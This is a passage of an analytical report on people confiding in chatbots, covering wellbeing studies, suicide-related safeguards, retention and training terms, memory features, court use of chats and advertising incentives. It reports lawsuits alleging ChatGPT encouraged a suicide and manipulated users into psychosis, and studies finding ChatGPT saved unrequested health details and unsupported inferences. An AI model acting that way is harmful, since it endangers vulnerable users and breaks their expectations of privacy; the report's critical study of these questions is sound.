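Shi and colleagues found that using ChatGPT for a month did not change people's preference between a person and AI unless they talked about themselves. Among those who did, the share who would choose a person fell by about ten percentage points. This is the most direct experimental evidence that confiding in a chatbot could displace confiding in people. However, the groups differed before the first conversation by more than random assignment would usually produce. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and dropout may have differed between groups. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, which partly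 addresses these problems. They did not measure whether anyone confided less in friends, and most people in every group would still have chosen a person.

People were more likely to shift towards AI if their chatbot had often validated their feelings, expressed empathy or shown affection. How often it asked for personal information did not predict a change in either preference. The experiments in the previous section suggested that questions get people to disclose more, but warmth may do more to bring them back. These links are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, because a chatbot will offer more comfort to someone who brings it more problems.

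*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who disclosed more to chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI companions displace human contact.

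But the two surveys can't establish that order of events, because disclosure, time with people and later wellbeing were all measured in the second one. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have become unhappy and then confided more in a chatbot. Disclosure at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, only a very small indirect one through continued disclosure (−0.02, p = 0.048).

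Feeling supported by a chatbot may both reduce loneliness and add to it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction later, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A chatbot might comfort a shy student at first and later make it easier to avoid people. This study was observational too, and a stricter statistical model, meant to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, did not produce a usable result.

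### When someone discloses suicidal thoughts

Average effects matter less when someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because a single reply could affect whether that person gets help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as heise's *ChatGPT* assumed when reporting the announcement. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement can alter the estimate considerably. Its detection system also flags some people who are not at risk, and some people who are at risk will show no explicit signs.

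Some people who confide in a chatbot may have told nobody else. If a machine makes it easier to admit to symptoms, as it may have for soldiers in one experiment, it could also be a first step towards help for people at risk. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have recovered without Replika, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

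OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond with empathy, notice indirect signs of risk, and guide people to friends, family, professionals or crisis lines. Some laws now require companion chatbots to refer people to crisis lines. Doing all of this well in one reply is difficult. Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid alarming anybody may stop talking if it immediately recites a phone number. But a chatbot that only listens may become a substitute for people who could stay with the person.

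In OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The company deliberately chose hard cases, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. The test measured whether replies met OpenAI's guidelines, not whether people were safer afterwards. The clinicians who rated the model's replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is open to dispute.

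Long conversations pose a particular danger, since people who confide at length may be the most attached to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards could break down in long conversations and that the company's software sometimes underestimated the severity of content. The company later reported over 95% reliability in a test of difficult long conversations. It has also introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise warning signs within and across conversations. These summaries have to retain some of the context of a disclosure that the person may not want anyone to keep.

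In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to end her life (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, which appears to cover the same case, reports the allegation that the chatbot's design led to the death.

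Tech Justice Law, an American group that represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three more lawsuits in October 2026. One alleges that ChatGPT began discussing philosophy unprompted with a 15-year-old boy, who died by suicide, and over three months persuaded him to see life as suffering and death as a release. The other two allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis in users who are now recovering. The group expects the cases to join a coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in a San Francisco court.

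These are the plaintiffs' allegations. If courts find them true, they would show that particular people were gravely harmed, but not how often such harm happens. According to the complaint in the boy's case, the chatbot introduced the dangerous ideas itself, which would be a different kind of failure from a poor reply to a confidence.

### Who is likely to benefit and who is at risk

Confiding in a chatbot seems most likely to help people who want to talk to one, have a specific worry, and would otherwise keep it to themselves. The better evidence of longer-term benefits comes from programmes with a defined therapeutic purpose. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on wellbeing, also rates the evidence for structured therapeutic chatbots as stronger than the evidence for companions. It reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some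 groups of users, but finds no reliable estimate of how much chatbots cause either one in the population.

The people at greatest risk are probably those who regularly substitute a chatbot for other people, and those in a crisis that the chatbot handles badly. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people who tended to form strong emotional attachments became lonelier, and that people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. Someone with no friends nearby might gain a good deal of comfort without losing much human contact, but none of the trials above recruited isolated people and compared using a chatbot with having no support.

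The randomised trials found average effects on wellbeing close to zero, so harm to the average user can't be the reason to oppose rewarding companies for drawing out confidences. A stronger reason is Kirk and colleagues' finding that people came to rely on a chatbot more and disclose to it more easily without becoming any happier. A company that judged its product by how often people returned to confide could mistake that outcome for success.

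## Who can keep, read and reuse what a user confides

Even if confiding in a chatbot does Ines good, she may regret it if the wrong person later reads what she wrote. Suppose she tells it, "I don't love my husband any more. I've been putting money aside since March, and he has no idea." If she told her sister this, she would expect her sister to keep it secret without being asked.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on unspoken rules like this one. Under this theory, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is passed on. A fact can therefore be private without being secret. Ines's doctor can send her blood results to a specialist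 but not to her employer.

Chatbots are too new to have settled norms for handling what users confide. Users tend to borrow norms from conversations with friends or doctors, while companies write their own into their terms. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, see a breach of contextual integrity when people mention symptoms in one conversation and ChatGPT stores them in a lasting profile. Consumers rarely read privacy policies, as King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, so users' agreement to a company's terms is weak evidence of what they expected.

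### Who can read a chat

The company first stores Ines's message in her chat history on its servers. OpenAI generally keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. Google deletes Gemini conversations after 18 months by default, but users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026).

Some employees and contractors can read these conversations. OpenAI says authorised people may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a problem, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. At Google, reviewers read some chats, judge Gemini's replies and suggest better ones. The company disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers.

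That protects Ines less if she has mentioned her husband's name and the hospital where she works. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chat data they received.

Companies also use software to detect breaches of their rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that this software flags for up to two years and the scores it assigns for up to seven. Ines's message would probably not be flagged, but it might be if she wrote that she wanted to hurt her husband. Staff may therefore be most likely to read some of the most serious confidences.

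Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed it to share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. The previous version already allowed disclosure to protect someone's health or safety, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Therapists may also break a confidence to prevent serious harm, and Ines might think that reasonable, but a therapist would normally explain this before Ines began to talk.

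Who can read a confidence also depends on who provides the account. If Ines used a ChatGPT account from the hospital, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) would allow the hospital's administrators to see what she wrote, including anything about the dosing error. The work account would still give her more privacy from OpenAI, which does not train on data from business accounts by default.

### Training and deletion

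On personal accounts, the makers of the best-known chatbots train on conversations unless the user stops them. The table compares their terms in 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| People who may read chats to improve models | Authorised staff and contractors | Reviewers, including contractors | A small number of staff |
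| After the user deletes a chat | Removal within 30 days, except for de-identified copies and security or legal needs | Copies that reviewers have read remain for up to 3 years | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions such as flagged chats |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | No training; storage for up to 30 days | No training; storage for 72 hours | No training, unless flagged |

OpenAI issued a newer US policy in September 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* indicates that the new policy keeps the training default and allows personalised advertising to users on the Free and Go plans.

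Someone who has opted out can still make a conversation available to the company by rating a reply. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* permits training on the whole conversation if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. When a user submits feedback to Google, it also collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats, even if "Keep activity" is off, and may keep them for three years. If Ines gives a kind reply a thumbs up, what she confided could become training data.

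A user also cannot withdraw what she confided from a model already trained on it. If a Claude user opts out or deletes a chat, Anthropic stops using the data for future training, but it stays in existing models and in training already under way. Otherwise, the company may keep de-identified chats for training for up to five years.

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. *Updates to our consumer terms* (Anthropic, 2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms, after which they had to choose a training setting to continue using Claude. Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, whereas King and colleagues describe it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Existing users did have to choose, but the policy now allows training unless a user refuses.

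King and colleagues compared 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Meta offered no clear way to opt out and could keep chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft reported removing names, contact details and other sensitive data from chats before training. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Some of these terms may have changed since, as Anthropic's did.

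Temporary chats come closest to what Ines would expect from her sister, but they still fall short of it. Google may still have people read them for safety reasons. A temporary ChatGPT conversation can draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off. Some customised versions of ChatGPT also send information to other companies, which may keep it for more than 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

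OpenAI and Google both tell users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic recommends care with health records and financial details. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone who opened the chatbot to talk about an illness or a debt.

### Memories that users did not request

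A memory feature can carry Ines's message into later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT remembers, using chat histories from 80 regular users recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. These users obtained and donated their histories in the same way as Karnam and colleagues' participants, and the two samples probably overlap. About a third of Dash and Wu's participants were from the United States, and most of the others were from Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Nearly three-quarters were men.

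The histories of 65 participants contained 2,050 memories. The researchers searched the message before each one for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. The search could have missed requests in other words or languages, so the true share of unrequested memories may be somewhat lower. Zaman and Hoque studied 1,057 participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still classed over 95% of memories as unrequested.

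Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label what the memories contained. They found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the memories and psychological information, such as wishes, plans, beliefs or emotions, in 52%. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

The 52% of memories classed as psychological were less intimate than that label suggests. Nearly three-quarters of them recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference, and only 14% recorded an emotion. One noted that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. The 28% figure for personal data is less certain, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, compared with 93% for psychological information.

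The findings on health are more troubling. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked it to, yet its memory contained health information about 35% of participants. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21% of their participants' conversations, though their definition included diet and exercise. They also found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses, so someone who once asked about a week of poor sleep might be recorded as having insomnia.

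Ines may be glad if she doesn't have to repeat the whole story to a chatbot next week, just as she wouldn't have to with her sister. But her sister would also know not to mention the savings while Ines and her husband were planning a holiday together. A chatbot that mentioned the savings while the couple were both looking at the screen would break the norms of the first conversation without sending anything outside the company.

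Both studies examined memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time. OpenAI has since introduced "dreaming", a background process that learns from many conversations and keeps an updated overall picture of the user. The 96% figure does not describe this newer system, in which users have even less need to ask for each memory to be saved. Google lets users edit or delete a summary of what Gemini has learned about them, and warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise replies.

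### Conclusions the user never stated

A profile can also contain things that nobody told the chatbot. Ines did not say she was leaving her husband. If a system recorded "User is planning a divorce", that might be right, or she might only want some money of her own in case things get worse.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare memories with what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stated directly by users, or nearly so, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access, and others were guesses. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is probably true and is harmless if wrong, but a wrong guess about a user's marriage could do considerable harm.

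The paper also reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but this figure measures average word overlap. A memory could repeat most of Ines's words and still misstate her intentions. The comparison also counted earlier memories as part of a user's history, so a mistaken memory could seem grounded because it repeated an earlier mistake.

Inferences are a problem for contextual integrity because the user never chose to share them. Ines can choose not to mention her savings, but she can't withhold a conclusion she doesn't know the system has drawn. OpenAI also has users delete conversations and saved memories separately, so she might delete her message and leave the conclusion saved.

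### Chats as evidence

If Ines and her husband divorced, his lawyers might look for hidden savings, and her message would show that she had been hiding money and which month she started. They could demand the message from her even if the company never volunteered it. A court could also compel her sister to testify, because the law generally gives friends and siblings no right to keep each other's secrets. But the lawyers would have to guess whom Ines had told, and her sister might not recall the details, whereas a chat history records her exact words with dates and is easy to search.

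The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), reported that a growing number of Americans have had private chats made public in court. Police and opponents in a civil lawsuit can seek such records.

A lawsuit can also affect the chats of people who have nothing to do with it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted. If Ines had deleted her message that summer, OpenAI would still have kept it. OpenAI complied while challenging the order, which it considered incompatible with its privacy standards. The order did not require OpenAI to hand over the records, and the company's duty to keep new ones ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs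 a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

The leading case on privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of evidence, is *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read a man's exchanges with Claude about his own defence. Bradley Heppner was facing a securities fraud investigation and already had lawyers, but he used Claude without their direction to prepare 31 documents about his legal position, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. Agents had seized devices containing the documents from his home, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v. Heppner*, so deleting his Anthropic account would not have kept the documents from prosecutors.

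In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. According to Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*, Rakoff found that Heppner's chats failed at least two of these requirements, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. In ruling on confidentiality, Rakoff relied heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to keep chats, train on them and disclose them to the authorities, according to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026).

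A company's terms can therefore weaken a user's legal position even if no employee reads the chat. But Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case-Strategy Communications with Gen-AI Tool Not Privileged* suggests that courts will be more likely to accept a claim of privilege when a provider promises stricter confidentiality, as some do for business customers.

A week before Rakoff issued his written opinion, a magistrate judge in Michigan was more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT, because they were part of her preparation for the case. Other courts need not follow either decision, since both came from individual trial judges. Even the Michigan ruling would be little help to Ines, who was not preparing for a lawsuit when she wrote about her marriage.

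### Why doctors and lawyers are different

If Ines told a lawyer or a therapist the same thing, she would have two kinds of protection. Professional confidentiality would forbid them to volunteer it to others, and privilege could let her stop them from revealing it even if a court asked. Both protections have exceptions. US federal courts recognise privilege for conversations with lawyers and, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), with psychotherapists. They recognise no general privilege between doctor and patient, although many states do.

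Rakoff treated Claude differently because of the relationship as well as the privacy policy. As Venable notes, he wrote that privilege depends on a "trusting human relationship" with someone who has fiduciary duties (must put the client's interests first) and faces professional discipline. A lawyer who told Ines's husband about the savings could lose their licence to practise. Claude has no such licence, and Anthropic has not taken on a lawyer's duties to its users.

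The Supreme Court gave a more practical reason for the privilege in *Jaffee*: patients would say less if they knew that their therapist might have to testify, and therapy would suffer. That argument is weaker for chatbots, since millions of people already confide in them without a privilege. But it would be somewhat stronger if users are candid only because they overestimate how private their chats are.

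### What users believe

Many users seem to misunderstand who can use what they confide, as DuckDuckGo's survey suggested about both training and subpoenas. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite studies in which users incompletely or inaccurately understood how chatbots process their data, and many either didn't know they could opt out of training on ChatGPT or didn't understand how opting out worked. In a British study they cite, people lacked reliable ways to protect their privacy. Zaman and Hoque cite evidence that most users expect a sensitive disclosure to stay within the conversation where they made it, but memory features are designed to carry information into later conversations.

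These mistakes may make people more willing to confide, since *Digital Confessions* linked perceived anonymity to more intimate disclosures. Correcting them might still reduce confiding less than one would expect. Ines may be much less bothered by a contractor she will never meet than by a colleague on her ward, and choose the chatbot even after reading its terms. Researchers could test this by explaining the terms to half of a group of users before they begin to talk, then comparing what each half discloses.

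## Whether developers earn more when users confide

When Ines writes to a chatbot at four in the morning, the company that runs it pays for the computing power and may earn nothing from the conversation. Whether it gains from her confidences in the long run depends on how it makes its money. People who worry that companies will draw out confidences for profit rely on an argument like this:

1. People who confide in a chatbot use it more, stay with it longer or give its developer more valuable data.
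2. The developer can turn some of that into revenue.
3. Computing costs, a damaged reputation and legal liability do not cancel the gain.
4. The developer therefore earns more if its chatbot gets people to confide more.

The argument is about what earns developers money, which may not be what anyone at the company intends. It also assumes that confidences a chatbot elicits have the same effect as those people volunteer. Ines may be a loyal user because she had nobody else to tell, and a contented colleague might not become loyal if a chatbot prodded him to discuss his marriage.

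### Whether people who confide come back more

Some experiments suggest that confiding in AI makes people more likely to use it again. In Shi and colleagues' study, participants were more inclined to choose AI next time if they had just talked to it about their feelings. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI. But neither study measured whether anyone kept paying for a chatbot.

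In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people given personal topics talked to ChatGPT for slightly less time each day than those who could discuss anything. Some may have stopped once they had dealt with the day's prompt, but there was no sign that confiding made them talk longer. Emotional conversations seem to be concentrated among heavy users, but heavy users have more conversations of every kind and may already have had more to talk about.

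Advertisers pay to reach people who are about to buy something, so the most intimate information is also not necessarily the most useful to them. PPC Land (2026) reports that Criteo, an advertising technology company, studied 500 American retailers in February 2026 and found that visitors from chatbots such as ChatGPT bought something about 1.5 times as often as visitors from other referral channels. Many of the chatbot visitors had presumably been asking about products. Ines may be worth much more to advertisers when she asks which mattress is best for a bad back than when she says she no longer loves her husband, which reveals far more about her but doesn't obviously mean she is shopping.

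Some subjects, such as weight, are both intimate and commercial. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites a measurement company's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT ads than it paid on average through its paid search ads. OpenAI chose that result for an announcement aimed at advertisers, and the result does not show whether the customers had confided anything to ChatGPT.

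### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month. A typical subscriber sends 300 messages a month, and each costs the company 1 cent to answer, so the company makes $17 a month per subscriber. If churn, the share of subscribers who leave, is 10% a month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and is worth $17 ÷ 0.10, or $170. These figures are invented.

If confiding doubles the number of messages and churn stays at 10%, the monthly profit falls to $14 and the subscriber's value to $140. The company earns more only if churn drops below 14 ÷ 170, or about 8.2%, which means losing about eight of every 100 subscribers each month instead of ten.

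Now suppose the chatbot is free and earns 2 cents a message from advertising. At 300 messages a month, the company makes $3 a month from each user, or $30 over the time the user stays. If users send twice as many messages, the total doubles to $60, even if they don't stay any longer.

| Value of one user, with 10% monthly churn | 300 messages a month | 600 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $170 | $140 |
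| Ads beside every message | $30 | $60 |
| Ads beside the original 300 messages only | $30 | $0 |

The bottom row covers a company that refuses to show ads beside confidences. The 300 extra messages then bring in nothing and cost $3 a month, which eliminates the company's profit. To recover the $3, the company would have to show ads beside half of the extra messages, or learn enough from them to charge 3 cents instead of 2 for each ad beside users' other messages.

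A company that sells subscriptions earns the most when subscribers stay longer without sending more messages. If churn fell to 8%, a subscriber who still sent 300 messages would be worth about $212 to the company. A chatbot's memory could keep people subscribed without making them write more, since Ines would have to explain her marriage again if she switched to a rival.

The example leaves out free users who later subscribe, the cost of attracting users, and any value the messages have as training data. It treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. It also gives every message the same cost, although replies late in a long conversation usually cost more because the model has more text to process. The doubling of messages is an assumption that Fang and colleagues' trial does not support.

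The example's assumption about advertising income is also generous. According to PPC Land, OpenAI set a price of $60 per thousand ad views in January 2026, but by late April some ads cost as little as $25 per thousand, or 2.5 cents a view. At that lower price, a company would need an ad beside four messages in five to earn 2 cents a message. By August, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). Spread over more than 1.2 billion weekly users, that is less than $1 per user per year, compared with $72 in the example. The average is higher for people who see ads, because many users subscribe to plans without ads or live in countries where ads had not yet launched.

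### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It limited the test to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Ads do not appear on more expensive plans or business accounts, in temporary chats, or on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18.

The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses them based on the current conversation, the ad's text, and the advertiser's instructions and bid. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Personalisation was on by default at launch, according to Edwards (2026), *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Users who turn it off still see ads related to their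 current chat.

Joseph Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, tested ChatGPT's ad system by buying two ads that told users OpenAI hires people to read chats. Cox explains in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026) that advertisers can write "context hints" describing the conversations they want to appear beside, and 404 Media asked for people who were discussing privacy. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to its users. A list needs at least 25,000 matches before advertisers can target the people on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI told Cox that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched.

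Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people viewed or clicked an ad. OpenAI says they never receive chats, memories or names, although they do see anything a user writes to them through an ad. PPC Land reports that since April, OpenAI's US privacy policy has also allowed the company to receive data from advertisers about what people buy, so that it can measure whether ads work.

Confidences can reach advertising companies by accident or through careless design, regardless of a chatbot's advertising rules. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, tested nine chatbots and found that six passed chat titles or links to outside trackers. It also found that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after users rejected cookies. A title such as "Leaving my husband" would reveal a good deal even if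 no one received the conversation itself.

In Europe, OpenAI's privacy policy now distinguishes ads that use past chats, which require the user's consent, from generic ads that use the current chat, location, time of day and device type (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). According to OpenAI's help page, personalised ads are not available there at first.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. It had more than 600 advertisers by late March, 20,000 in late August according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and over 100,000 in 89 countries by 21 October according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. (The Information counts 83 countries.) The rules have also changed often, with four changes between March and mid-August according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The table combines the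 change log in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) with the main changes to the product, including those in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* and *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

| 2026 | What changed after the February launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | First published ad policies; plans for Canada, Australia and New Zealand | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| April | No automatic block on ads in medical, legal and financial advice; self-service ad buying; ads for people who are not logged in; purchase data from advertisers | OpenAI, PPC Land |
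| May | Published standards for reviewing ads | OpenAI |
| July | Rules for advertisers; clearer limits on health and finance ads | OpenAI |
| August | Launch in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea; clarified rules on housing and job ads; ads for legal services in the US | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| September | Launch in Southeast Asia and Taiwan; explicit right to refuse ads that conflict with OpenAI's interests | OpenAI, OpenAI |
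| October | Ads with pictures while ChatGPT generates an image; more ways to measure sales; 26 more countries | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| November | More detail on which conversations are too sensitive for ads | OpenAI |

### Whether OpenAI can earn money from a confidence

At launch, OpenAI said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The April change narrowed this restriction. A spokesperson said that suitable contexts might include general questions about exercise or diet, and that the company was not putting ads widely into medical, legal or financial conversations, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*.

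The November version of the policy rules out ads in conversations that reveal emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. These topics cover much of what people confide. Ines's message about her husband should carry no ad. Her dosing error is harder to classify, since OpenAI's software might label it as emotional vulnerability or as a question about work. Under the policy, a passing reference to something sensitive does not necessarily keep ads out. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) casts doubt on whether ChatGPT can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive.

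If the rules work, the deepest confidences earn OpenAI nothing directly, as in the bottom row of the invented example. They could still earn it money indirectly, because someone who comes back to talk about a divorce may also ask about hotels and headphones in chats that can carry ads. The rules also restrict only where ads appear, and neither OpenAI's ad policies nor its help page clearly prevents a sensitive chat from influencing an ad in a later one. If Ines wrote about her secret savings on Monday and asked for help with a budget on Tuesday, Monday's chat would carry no ad but might conceivably affect which bank's ad she saw on Tuesday. OpenAI could settle this by stating that it excludes sensitive chats from personalisation.

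### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta can profit from a conversation without putting an ad in it. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might later see ads for boots. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the UK or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to show people ads, but its examples did not include unhappy marriages or debt. Using conversations this way is closer to what critics fear than an ad for meal kits under a recipe, because a chatbot that people confide in could raise the price of ads across Meta's other products.

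Google has kept ads out of Gemini but shows them in other AI products. A February 2026 news report, reposted by DeMarco in *Yuppie Dystopia*, cites no plan for ads in Gemini but notes that Google.com shows ads related to people's exchanges with its search chatbot. According to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), Google announced ads in its AI-written search summaries in October 2024. Microsoft had long shown ads in its Copilot chatbot and was then planning a feature that would draw on the whole conversation instead of only the latest message.

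Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude, and it promoted that promise during the 2026 Super Bowl with commercials in which ads interrupted private conversations with an AI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Altman has a point about access, because somebody has to pay for free users. Even without ads, Anthropic has the same incentives as any company that sells subscriptions. It gains if people stay because Claude knows them well, and it can train on their chats unless they opt out.

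### Companion apps

Companion apps come closest to charging for intimacy. Replika has reserved romantic relationships for paying users. In 2023, Character.AI introduced a $9.99 monthly subscription that offered faster replies and let people skip the queue at busy times, so heavy users had the most reason to buy it.

When the subscription price is low, talkative users can be less profitable. At $10 a month and with the other invented figures unchanged, a user who sends 300 messages is worth $70 and one who sends 600 is worth $40. The heavier user would be worth more only if their churn fell below 5.7%. Companion apps can reduce the problem by running smaller, cheaper models, but they depend heavily on keeping people attached and have less to sell to someone who no longer wants to talk. If Ines stopped confiding in ChatGPT, she might keep paying for help with spreadsheets, whereas a lonely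 Replika user who made friends might cancel.

Prices cannot show whether people who reveal more are more likely to subscribe. People may pay for a voice, a romantic role-play or a shorter wait, none of which requires confiding.

### Hitzig's objection and OpenAI's answer

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the advertising test began. In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that ChatGPT's users had "generated an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed it had no ulterior agenda. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes examples, including medical fears and relationship problems.

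Hitzig does not object to all advertising. Hitzig predicts that OpenAI's first ads will follow its principles but that later ones may not, because advertising will give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". The precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with social media's pursuit of attention. Hitzig would prefer OpenAI to fund free access with profits from business customers, accept independent oversight, or let a trust or cooperative control users' data.

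OpenAI answers with the principles it had published a few weeks earlier in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says there that ads do not influence ChatGPT's replies, that conversations stay private from advertisers, and that users can always choose a version without ads. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

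That commitment leaves room for other ways to profit from confiding. A user can come back every day for years without spending long in any one conversation, and in the invented example revenue depends on the number of messages and months. Hitzig's essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, cites reports that OpenAI already optimised for daily active users, though this concerns how companies shape a model's behaviour as much as how they sell ads.

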